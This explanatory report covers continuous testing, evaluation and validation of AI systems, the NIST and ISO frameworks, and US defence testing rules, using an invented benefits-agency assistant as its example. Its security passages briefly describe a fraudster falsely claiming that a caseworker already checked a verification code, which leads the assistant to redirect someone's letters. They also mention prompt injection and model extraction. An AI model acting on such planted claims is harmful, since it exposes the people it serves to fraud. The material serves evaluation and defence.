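# Continuous testing, evaluation and validation of AI systems, and how security and robustness are reported to executives

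## What continuous testing, evaluation, verification and validation are

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the process of checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets its objectives. Developers do it before they release a system, buyers before they accept one, and operators for as long as the system runs. In continuous TEVV, an organisation keeps testing the system after release, both after each change and at set intervals, and takes measurements from live use in between. Much of the vocabulary comes from quality management and software engineering, but people in AI often use the same words with different meanings.

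### The four terms

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) defines the four terms. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards.) Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a documented method to determine whether or how far something meets stated criteria. The method can rest on numbers, judgement or both. Verification is evaluation of whether a system meets the specification it was built to, and validation is evaluation of whether it meets the needs of a particular intended use. Validation therefore requires knowing the use, the setting and the organisation that owns the system. Testing is a method of evaluation that measures defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. Interviews and user surveys are other methods.

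An example makes the terms easier to tell apart. A public agency has an online assistant that answers questions about benefits and can change a claimant's address. (The agency, the assistant and every figure about them are invented.) The assistant is built on a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, which the agency rents from a vendor. The agency has added written instructions, a store of benefit rules, software that fetches the rules relevant to each question, a tool that writes to the claims database, and filters that block some inputs and outputs.

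Before buying, the agency evaluates three vendors' products against written criteria, partly by asking caseworkers to try them. It then runs a test of 400 benefit questions, using answers that caseworkers agreed in advance and the same marking rules every time. The specification requires a one-time code, sent to the claimant's phone, before any change of address. An engineer verifies this by reading the tool's configuration and attempting changes without a code. To validate the assistant, the agency watches claimants use it for their own business. Suppose the trials show that many people change their phone number and address in the same week, and so never receive the code. The assistant has then passed verification but failed validation, because it meets a specification that is wrong for these users.

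Machine-learning engineers use "model validation" differently, to mean scoring a newly trained model on reserved data, as *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) points out. A vendor who calls a model "validated" may mean only this, and may know nothing about how the buyer will use it. The same paper defines testing as something that requires running the system, so reading a configuration file could count as verification but not as a test. NIST has not settled its own definitions either. In August it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for combining evaluations, and asked for comments on the definitions of all four terms. Anyone who writes "validated" in a contract or board paper should define it.

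### The model and the system around it

The agency's vendor publishes scores for its model running inside software the vendor chose, but the agency will run the model inside different software. This software, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, feeds the model its context, runs its tools and determines when to stop. The harness can have a large effect on scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks called SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

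A result from one model on one benchmark could be a fluke, but *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) covers many more cases, drawn from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a related set of 500 tasks. Among models entered with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 15.6 percentage points. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, because teams of different skill submitted entries at different times. Repeat entries of the same model and harness also differed, by a median of 5.4 points, but the gap between harnesses was almost three times as large. The paper concludes that the choice of harness and the choice of model have effects of the same order of magnitude.

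A change of harness can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across harnesses, where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another made up of web-browsing tasks, though the uncertainty around the lower figure was wide (from almost 0 to 0.58). The paper recommends that an organisation planning to deploy a particular combination of model and harness treat the harness as part of what is being measured.

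Parts of the benefits assistant outside the model can fail even when the model performs well. The model may read every passage correctly and still quote last year's rate because nobody replaced the old document in the store. It may refuse every request for another person's data while the address tool accepts any claim number. NIST similarly warns in its outline that an organisation that defines system security as model security will get findings that leave out the infrastructure. Claimants are also part of the system, and one who does not mention a second job will get an answer that is correct for the details given but not for their actual circumstances. The agency can use model scores to discard weak candidates, but a good score cannot validate the assistant because it does not cover the agency's instructions, documents, tools, filters or users.

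### Functionality, reliability, robustness and security

Functionality is how well the system performs its tasks under normal conditions. If a claimant plainly asks for the savings limit for housing support and the assistant gets it wrong every time, the assistant has a functionality problem.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), citing an international standard, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An assistant that is asked for the same savings limit in twenty conversations and gets it wrong in one has a reliability problem, even though it can pass a demonstration.

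Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance when circumstances vary. The assistant can fail at this without anyone intending harm. For example, it might give a claimant the rules for the wrong benefit because they misspelled the name, or confirm a change of address that never went through because the claims database responded slowly.

Security is resistance to people who deliberately try to make the system fail, leak information or act against its owner. Security fails if, for example, a fraudster tells the assistant that a caseworker has already checked the code, and the assistant redirects another person's letters to the fraudster's address.

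The same weakness can be both a robustness problem and a security problem, depending on how often it is triggered. Ordinary users occasionally hit a phrasing that makes the system fail, while an attacker searches for one and reuses it. A system that handles 99% of natural variations may therefore offer little protection against someone searching for the remaining 1%.

Authors also draw these boundaries differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defines safety as limits on how severe a failure can be. It excludes deliberate attacks, so a "reliability score" based on this definition would include robustness but not measure security.

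### From design to operation

TEVV continues throughout a system's life. The table takes the tasks from NIST's *Appendix A*, which describes who does what in AI projects, and applies them to the benefits assistant.

| Stage | What evaluators examine | On the benefits assistant | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Assumptions behind the design, the data and the planned measurements | Do the 400 test questions resemble what claimants ask? | Caseworkers, data scientists, legal and privacy staff |
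| Development | The model | Does the model answer correctly when it has the right rule in front of it? | The vendor's engineers, the agency's developers |
| Deployment | The complete system in its setting, including integration, user experience and legal compliance | Does a new address arrive in the claims database? Do claimants understand the answers? | System integrators, caseworkers, trial users, evaluators |
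| Operation | Live performance, incidents, unexpected behaviour, complaints and redress | How many letters went to a wrong address, and how quickly did staff correct them? | Operators, auditors, compliance staff, management |

Evaluation at the design stage is easy to skip because there is nothing to run yet, but mistakes made then carry into later stages. If the agency takes its test questions from telephone logs, the sample leaves out people who never phone, and every later score will leave them out too.

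NIST adds that the people who verify and validate should ideally not be the people who test and evaluate, and in its framework it describes separation from the model's builders as best practice. NIST also observes in its outline that a model's developer understands the model but rarely knows what resellers and customers will do with it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. For example, the agency can't inspect the vendor's training data, and the vendor has never met a claimant. Each therefore needs information from the other, including notice when something changes.

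### Why results expire

An evaluation result describes one version of a system, in one setting, at one time. It may no longer hold if the vendor replaces the model, an official rewrites a line of the instructions, or the legislature raises a benefit rate a week before the rule store is updated. The same is true if claimants who have come to trust the assistant start asking it about tax, or if someone publishes a new way to trick language models, which earlier security tests could not have included. Engineers call some of these changes drift, which means a shift over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier results less valid. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists drift among the reasons why AI may need more frequent maintenance than ordinary software.

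Anthropic's coding product got worse in March and April 2026, although the company had not degraded the underlying model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes around the model. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. Then a bug made the software discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, but only in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. Code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use all missed it. Finally, engineers added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions from that instruction, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, showed a 3% drop on one of them. Few organisations test as much as Anthropic does, so the agency should expect to miss similar problems. Its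 400 questions, each asked in a fresh session, would never have triggered the idle-session bug.

Language models usually produce their output partly by chance, so an unchanged system can behave differently when given the same input again. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, give this as one reason why tests before release need to be complemented by measurements afterwards. Suppose the assistant records a wrong address in one of every 200 changes (an invented rate). The probability that 100 independent trial changes all succeed is 0.995 to the power of 100, or about 61%, so the agency would more likely than not see a perfect test. At 5,000 changes a month, it would then send about 25 people's letters to the wrong place every month. A test result for such a system is an estimate from a sample and should be reported with the number of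 trials.

### Where the practice came from

Systematic evaluation of this sort of technology predates current AI systems. NIST began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification, according to its page *SI measurement and evaluation*. NIST uses "SI", for "super intelligence", as its name for the field on that page. The definitions of verification and validation come from the ISO 9000 quality management standards, and the test procedures come from software engineering. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI.

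The continuous part comes mainly from DevOps, which joins software development to operations and builds automated tests into every step of delivery. Rao and colleagues say it consolidated around 2008. MLOps followed, with automated monitoring for conventional machine-learning models, such as those that sort applications or predict demand. Rao and colleagues judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI needs. One reason is that an automated test needs a known right answer. A payroll program has one for every input, but a free-text explanation of somebody's entitlement may have many acceptable versions. Rao and colleagues also report that in live use, correct answers to compare against often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist. A server dashboard can show that an assistant replied in two seconds without error even when the reply gave the claimant the wrong idea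 of what they are owed.

### Few numbers for four qualities

The executives who decide whether the assistant stays in service will not read thousands of test records, so they need a few numbers. One number is not enough to summarize functionality, reliability, robustness and security. For example, one hypothetical version of the assistant might score 96 for functionality, 90 for reliability, 88 for robustness and 60 for security, while another scores 84, 84, 83 and 83. Both average 83.5, but the first fails to stop four attacks in ten. The scores also have different units, since one might count correct answers and another blocked attacks, and a wrong opening time is less serious than a stolen payment. Nor can executives infer one quality from another. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They average some of their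 measures but keep safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide a system that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a reason to report the lowest score next to any average. The lowest score still depends on which attacks and conditions were tested.

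## Voluntary frameworks and standards

A voluntary framework gives an organisation a vocabulary, a list of tasks to consider and a way to divide them among its staff. The benefits agency can use one to plan its testing without inventing the whole process, but it still has to write the tests itself. It can leave out any part that does not suit it, unless a law or a contract makes the framework binding.

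Some frameworks are guidelines that a government agency publishes on its own authority. According to NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a standard in the strict sense is a document that experts have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved. Much of the work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

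The main frameworks and standards set no score that an AI system must reach, so a vendor's claim to follow one means little by itself. The agency should ask what the vendor evaluated, at which stages, who did the work, what evidence they kept, and whether the document the vendor cites sets a pass mark.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, released on 26 January 2023 for organisations of any size in any sector, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under govern, the benefits agency would name who owns the assistant, who tests it and who can switch it off. Under map, it would write down what the assistant is for, who uses it and what could go wrong, such as a claimant's letters going to a fraudster. Under measure, testers would find out how often these problems occur. Under manage, the agency's leaders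 would decide whether to accept each risk, reduce it or withdraw the assistant. Govern covers the whole organisation, and the agency can repeat the other three for each system.

TEVV belongs mostly to the measure function, but its quality depends on the other functions. Testers choose what to measure from the risks listed under map. If nobody at the agency thought of claimants who change their phone number and address in the same week, no test will cover them. A good test also achieves little if nobody has the authority to delay a launch.

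NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, recommends starting with the most significant risks and documenting any that the organisation will not or cannot measure. For the agency, this means testing for wrong addresses before wrong opening times. It may be unable to count the claimants who leave a conversation misunderstanding what they are owed. If so, it should record that gap where executives can see it.

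NIST sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the agency decides to accept one wrong address in every 200 changes, tests the assistant, finds that error rate and files the result. It has followed the framework, even though some claimants' letters go to the wrong address every month.

The Playbook also turns NIST's advice about separating testers from builders into specific actions. In the text that myctrl.tools reprints, NIST tells organisations to use separate testing teams, so that they can decide independently, and to examine what incentives the testing process gives people to find risks. If the agency's project manager gets a bonus for launching on time and also signs off the final test, the manager has an incentive to overlook risks. The advice is fairly easy to satisfy, because the testers can be colleagues who were not front-line developers of the system, and outside assessors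 are optional.

Whether an assessment by colleagues is enough depends on who has to believe the result. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats self-assessment and independent evaluation as serving different purposes, with self-assessment often the starting point for independent work. Many commenters told NTIA they wanted developers and deployers to assess themselves, ideally with the NIST framework. A careful self-assessment may satisfy an agency's own director, but a legislator who suspects the agency of hiding problems has less reason to accept it.

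NIST's own pages list no version 2.0 of the framework, draft or final, although several websites have announced one. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update* (2026), a vendor's blog post, dates a draft to 8 April 2026 and describes a new profile for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answering questions. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, records that on 7 April the agency released a concept note for a profile that would apply the existing framework to critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The blogger may have confused the two, and the post contains at least one clear factual error, placing Washington DC in Illinois.

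NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction does not mention testing methods, but it could affect what organisations test for, because the framework associates fairness with trustworthy systems. NIST will update the Playbook only after revising the framework. Until then, contracts that cite the NIST framework should specify version 1.0.

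A change in federal terminology has also made current documents harder to find. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order, but the page still lists the framework under its old name.

### A draft standard for TEVV

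The Risk Management Framework calls for TEVV but does not explain in detail how its parts fit together. NIST hopes an international standard will do so and is writing the first version itself. Commenters had told NIST that AI standards were urgent and that a wider range of people should help write them, but consensus takes longer when more people are involved.

NIST does much of the work on a standard before the formal process begins. It chooses a topic, publishes an outline, takes comments from anyone, writes a full text and revises it after further comments. It then submits the result, which it calls a zero draft, to a standards body. NIST cannot turn the text into an international standard alone, and government agencies are only one of many groups that take part in the US system.

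The TEVV text would go first to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If that committee proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, its outcome will depend on the usual negotiations among national bodies. NIST expects to have no more influence then than an ordinary contributor and does not plan to maintain the document. The final standard could therefore differ a good deal from the zero draft, or SC 42 could decline the project.

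#### Why the outline prescribes no methods

NIST's 2025 outline explains how to choose an evaluation and leaves the choice to the organisation. NIST took this approach because it thinks the field is changing too fast for a detailed technical standard, and that suitable methods depend on the system, its stage of development and the purpose of the evaluation. It plans to list common methods in an appendix, which it expects to be incomplete.

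NIST proposes a sequence of decisions rather than a set of methods. An organisation states its objectives, turns them into requirements and then selects activities that can show whether the system meets those requirements. The agency's objective might be that letters reach the right person. The requirement would then be the one-time code, and the activities would be the engineer's checks and the trials with claimants. Money, time and the limits of each method constrain every step. The number of combinations of components and situations also grows far faster than any testing budget, so the agency has to choose which combinations to leave untested.

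NIST would have evaluators explain such choices and report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, how far the results generalise and how a change in the surroundings might affect them. A buyer can use that list even without a finished standard. If a vendor reports an accuracy figure without these details, the buyer cannot interpret the figure.

NIST's documents differ somewhat on whether methods are ready to standardise. The March 2026 slides list TEVV methods and metrics as both urgent and ready, while the outline rules out specific methods for now. The difference may partly come from the kind of AI in question. The outline describes methods for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as relatively mature. The slides list test datasets and conformity assessment (checking a product or organisation against a standard) as needing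 more scientific work first.

#### What industry asked for

Three industry groups sent NIST comments on 12 September 2025. One of them, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. It contrasted this kind of AI with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray. Engineers know the classifier's inputs and outputs and roughly how it can fail, so they can write requirements for it. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, and nobody can list its capabilities and risks fully in advance.

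The Forum also asked NIST to distinguish the evaluation of models from the evaluation of systems, because developers add safeguards to a model before release and some risks appear only in the finished application. It wanted specialists such as virologists to take part in tests of dangerous capabilities. It also recommended measuring marginal risk, or the danger that a system adds to what people can already do with other tools. By this measure, a model that repeats a laboratory procedure from a textbook adds little risk. But the other tools can include rival AI products, so each new model may add only slightly to the danger of the one before while the total danger keeps growing.

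TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, welcomed NIST's decision not to mandate methods but wanted firmer advice. It asked NIST to move adversarial testing out of the appendix and make it a core step for high-risk systems. It also asked for guidance on "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so the defenders can check their fixes. For AI agents, it proposed testing whether they can safely use databases and other outside systems, which would apply directly to the assistant's address tool. It also suggested a severity scale, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws, so that organisations treat critical faults more urgently than minor ones.

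TechNet also objected that the outline does not explicitly recommend continuous monitoring after release. The objection is fair, because NIST wrote only that plans "may need to include" continuous evaluation or regular re-evaluation, depending on the objectives. An organisation could interpret that wording as allowing it to test only once.

All eight requests made by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) also appear in TechNet's letter, several in similar words, so the two letters are weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The Chamber did not repeat TechNet's requests for more automated testing and a library of standard metrics. It argued generally that voluntary standards leave room for rapid technical change while keeping companies accountable. All three groups represent businesses that build or use AI, which would have to pay for any tests a standard required.

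#### Where the text stands

In March 2026 NIST was turning the outline and the comments into draft text. On 29 May it renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST widened its goals to include innovation and adoption and set up six task groups, one of them for the TEVV zero draft. In its July *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

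On 30 July, NIST's project page still had only an outline for the TEVV standard, more than ten months after the comment deadline. NIST had already released a companion zero draft, on public documentation for models and datasets, for comment that month. The TEVV text still needed public comment, submission to INCITS/AI and negotiation in SC 42, so no vendor could yet conform to the planned standard.

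A vendor might instead mention that it is a member of the consortium, but membership is not evidence about a product. NIST requires members who announce their collaboration with it to use set wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse them.

### ISO/IEC standards for management and testing

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. The organisation must assess its risks, document how it verifies and validates its systems, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. Outside bodies can already audit and certify organisations against the standard. According to NIST's slides, some people regard 42001 and its accompanying standards as SC 42's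 flagship products. Related projects include ISO/IEC 42003, which gives guidance on applying 42001, and ISO/IEC 42007, which covers schemes for assessing conformity.

The certificate covers the management system, not the performance of any product. If the agency's vendor holds one, an auditor has found that the vendor runs its AI work in the required way. The certificate doesn't show how often the model misreads a benefit rule. The agency should also check the scope printed on the certificate, because it may cover a different office or product line.

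The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the tests themselves. Part 2, a guide to applying existing software-testing standards to AI, was published in 2025 as a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. SC 42 is developing the series jointly with ISO and IEC's software-testing experts, and NIST's slides mention two parts on red teaming. NIST's outline notes that some uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with the term's use in other fields, so a shared definition would help. Because the parts are published separately, a contract should cite the part and year it relies on; a reference to the series alone would be too vague.

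Among other projects, ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance metrics for tasks such as classification and recommendation, and ISO/IEC 23282 covers metrics for language tasks. ISO/IEC 25570 covers assessing reliability, and ISO/IEC 27090 covers the security of AI systems. Standards on metrics can define how to calculate a score but let the buyer decide what score is acceptable.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

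NIST's advice on AI security draws on its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which many security teams already know. The framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve under the headings govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile picks out the outcomes that matter most in a particular setting. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) do this for AI in a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. They intend the profile to supplement existing frameworks, not replace them.

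The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" is about protecting AI systems, which for the agency include the vendor's model, the store of benefit rules and the address tool. "Defend" is about using AI to improve security, for example by noticing that forty claimants have moved to the same flat. "Thwart" is about countering attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A fraudster might use AI to imitate a claimant's voice on the telephone and persuade a caseworker to change an address, which could happen even if the agency had no assistant. Security tests of the assistant would cover only Secure, so a board that sees good results would still know little about Defend and Thwart.

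The profile organises security work but does not explain how to run an attack test or how many successful attacks are too many. NIST is also writing more detailed "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. Comments on the profile's preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to use them in a fuller public draft.

Even a voluntary document can acquire legal weight. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could use NIST's profile as a benchmark for whether an organisation took proper care. An agency that ignored it might then have to explain why after a breach.

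### The documents compared

The table applies the agency's questions to each document.

| Document | What evaluators examine | Stages | Who does the work | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | A system's risks and qualities such as reliability and security | Design to operation | The organisation, preferably with testers who did not build the system | Documented results, including what nobody could measure | None; the organisation decides how much risk to accept |
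| NIST's TEVV outline | Whether a system meets stated objectives | Any stage, depending on the objectives | Developers, buyers or outside assessors | Objectives, methods, reasons for choices, uncertainty | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | A repeating cycle of audits and reviews | Internal auditors, and a certification body if the organisation wants a certificate | Policies, records and audit findings | Requirements for the management system, but none for a product's performance |
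| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 2 | AI systems, by means of software-testing procedures | Wherever the organisation plans tests | Testers | Test plans, test cases and results | None |
| Draft Cyber AI Profile | Security outcomes across the organisation | From governance to recovery after an attack | Security and AI staff | Records of which outcomes the organisation achieves | None; the organisation sets its own targets |

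### Flexible frameworks and fixed tests

Without pass marks, test results from different agencies can mislead the people who compare them. In an invented example, two agencies have similar assistants. One lets its vendor ask 400 clearly written questions, once each, and reports 96% correct. The other hires outsiders to hold 2,000 conversations full of misspellings and interruptions, and reports 88%. Both agencies can say that they followed the NIST framework. A minister who compares the two numbers will probably prefer the first assistant, although the second may be better.

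Supporters of flexible frameworks argue that no single test would suit both a benefits assistant and an X-ray classifier. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) similarly describes NIST's TEVV-Athlon method as a way to help organisations build their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests". Like the vendor's model scores, a shared test would also leave out the agency's own rules and address tool.

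*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on private data. When every model answers the same questions, buyers can compare the scores, and keeping the questions private prevents developers from training models on them. Private questions can still become less useful, because models may improve until nearly all of them score close to 100%, or users may move on to tasks that the test doesn't contain. If the evaluators then replace the questions, they have to run some of the same models on both versions to tell whether a change in scores came from the models or from the test.

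A fair comparison requires the same questions, the same software around the model (the harness) and the same number of attempts. As the SWE-bench results showed, changing only the harness can move a model's score by many points. But each condition a test fixes may make it less representative of how a particular buyer will use the system.

NIST describes a version of this trade-off in its outline, with user satisfaction as the example. An evaluator can break satisfaction down into small measurements that a program collects, or can survey users. Narrower measurements tend to give more consistent results but may not capture what people mean by satisfaction. The same applies to robustness. A count of correct answers to misspelled questions is easy to repeat in another organisation but covers only a small part of the conditions that claimants create.

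TechNet's metrics library is an attempt at a compromise in which organisations would choose from a common list of mathematically defined metrics according to their needs. TechNet expects that buyers could then compare vendors. Common definitions would remove some confusion, but the results would still depend on the test conditions. If each attack attempt on a system has an independent 1% chance of success, a tester who makes one attempt per task will report that attacks succeeded on about 1% of tasks. A tester who makes 100 attempts per task will report 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Both figures are correctly calculated attack success rates for the same system, but they are not comparable, and a library that left out the number of attempts would make them appear so.

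How much a fixed test can achieve depends partly on how narrow the system is. The Frontier Model Forum's X-ray classifier does one job with one kind of input, so a common set of images could serve many hospitals, at least until their scanners or patients change. The benefits assistant accepts any text from any claimant, so the agency can reasonably use a common test to shortlist vendors, where comparison matters most, and then rely on its own tests to decide whether to launch. To let other agencies use those results, it should publish the questions or a sample of them, the system version, the harness, the number of attempts and who ran the tests.

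## What governments and regulators require

Binding rules remove some of the choices that voluntary frameworks leave to the organisation. If the benefits agency were part of the US federal government, the White House budget office might require it to test the assistant before launch. In an EU country, a law with heavy fines could apply, depending on whether the assistant only explains benefit rules or also judges who qualifies.

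Some rules are more binding than others. A statute stays in force until the legislature changes it, whereas a department can waive or rewrite its own manual. US bank supervisors work from guidance that is not law. Like the voluntary frameworks, most of these rules require tests but don't set the score a system must reach.

### US defence

#### The problem in 2023

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examines how the US Air Force tested AI. The report found that nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the department. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations the year before, but that chief lacked department-wide authority. It recommended giving the job to a general or senior civilian with the authority and money to do it.

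The committee also found that the military's way of writing requirements suited hardware better than AI. An aircraft has to meet largely static figures that officials set during its design, but an AI model's performance can change significantly with every update. Noisy or corrupted data can also make the model fail in ways engineers don't yet understand well. The committee worried that testers might discard a system that did better than expected because it missed one narrowly written requirement. It wanted designers, testers and users to work together continuously, with regression tests whenever someone retrained a model.

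#### Four kinds of testing

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published frameworks that divide AI testing into four parts. Each part can reveal failures that the others miss, as the benefits assistant shows.

- **Model testing** covers the data and algorithms, including bias, resilience and drift. The agency's 400 benefit questions belong here if engineers put them to the vendor's model alone.
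- **Systems integration testing** covers how the AI works with everything it connects to. It would catch an address change that the assistant confirms but the claims database never receives.
- **Human-systems integration testing** covers the people who work with the system: how far they trust it, how much mental effort it demands and whether they understand what it is doing. A caseworker who has approved 200 correct address changes may approve the next one without reading it. The software could pass every test and this failure would remain.
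- **Operational testing** covers the whole system in realistic conditions. For the agency, that could mean real claimants on the Monday after a benefit rate changes, when the telephone lines are full and fraudsters are active.

The CDAO called the frameworks a first step and said more detailed guidebooks would follow. The Defense Department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 and moved its public resources to a new website, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ("Department of War" is a secondary name the department has used since September 2025.) Eleven days after the renaming, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to give the public the kind of information the CDAO used to supply.

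#### The manual on operational testing

Department of Defense manuals impose duties on testers, whereas the CDAO's frameworks only offer guidance. The department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department acquires.

Before a system enters service, the manual requires a plan that keeps four sets of data apart. Developers train the model on the first set and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the fourth set from the developers. It must not repeat any example from the other three, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs, so it is the set that can show robustness. The agency could easily apply the same idea by giving its vendor 200 of the 400 questions and hiding the rest.

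The manual also requires each programme manager to write down which events after fielding will trigger new tests. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the model and what regression testing should follow. During operation, the test organisations must make it possible to detect drift in time and must support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

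These rules are demanding, but the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI. The department planned to extend it once test procedures for such systems had matured. On that wording, the manual does not cover GenAI.mil, the generative AI service the Pentagon has offered to millions of military members, civilian employees and contractors, and it would not cover a military version of the benefits assistant.

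#### The manual on cyber testing

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) covers all of the department's systems, so it applies to generative AI. The manual took effect on 25 February 2026. Developmental testing happens while engineers can still change the design, and the manual has them test, fix what they find and test again. The testers must be independent of the team that builds the system. Government staff must at least observe every cyber test that a contractor runs.

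A military system needs an official's authorisation to operate on the department's networks. The manual requires cyber testing before every such decision throughout the system's life. The official must receive all current results, so a programme manager can't pass on only the favourable ones. If testers find weaknesses in a delivered product that put the mission at risk, they recommend whether to accept the product or return it to the contractor.

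The manual is unusually specific about which changes to assess. They include each recurring software release, new components, upgrades, changes in connected systems or the mission, newly discovered vulnerabilities and new methods of attack. Under a rule like this, the agency would have to reassess its assistant after someone published a new attack, even if nobody had changed the assistant.

#### What Congress added

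The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections deal directly with testing.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to create a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address specific attacks, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text that a model reads) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it), and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department could build on its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which it had issued the previous July.

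*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The department must start with the most capable systems. Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and set no deadline for finishing the framework.

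*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team, under the head of the CDAO, to write one framework for assessing models across the whole department, with performance standards, test procedures and validation periods. The department must then use the framework on every "major" AI system.

The deadlines run over two years:

- **1 June 2026:** the assessment team exists (section 1533).
- **16 June 2026:** the AI security policy is in force (section 1512), and Congress has a progress report on the contractor framework (section 1513).
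- **31 August 2026:** Congress has a report on how well the department secures its AI (section 1512).
- **1 January 2027:** the department has named organisations to lead on particular uses of AI (section 1533).
- **1 June 2027:** the assessment framework is complete (section 1533).
- **1 January 2028:** the department has assessed all its major systems (section 1533).

Public sources don't make clear whether the department met the deadlines that have already passed. The three sections require the reports and briefings to go to committees of Congress but don't require anyone to publish them, so the public may never learn of a missed date. Another part of the act set a deadline for a committee on advanced AI. Three months after that deadline, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public material showing whether the committee existed.

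Basumallik and colleagues also criticise what section 1533 leaves out. They find it understandable that Congress set no performance thresholds, because such figures would soon be out of date. But Congress left terms such as "use case-based risk" undefined, which could make the team's progress hard to judge. The researchers are also concerned about the definition of a major system, which must have at least 500 users a year, be in operational use and affect an important information system. To take two invented examples, a payroll assistant with 5,000 users could be major, while a tool that helps 40 analysts choose targets would not be. The department could still assess the smaller tool, but section 1533 would not require it to.

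#### Pressure to move faster

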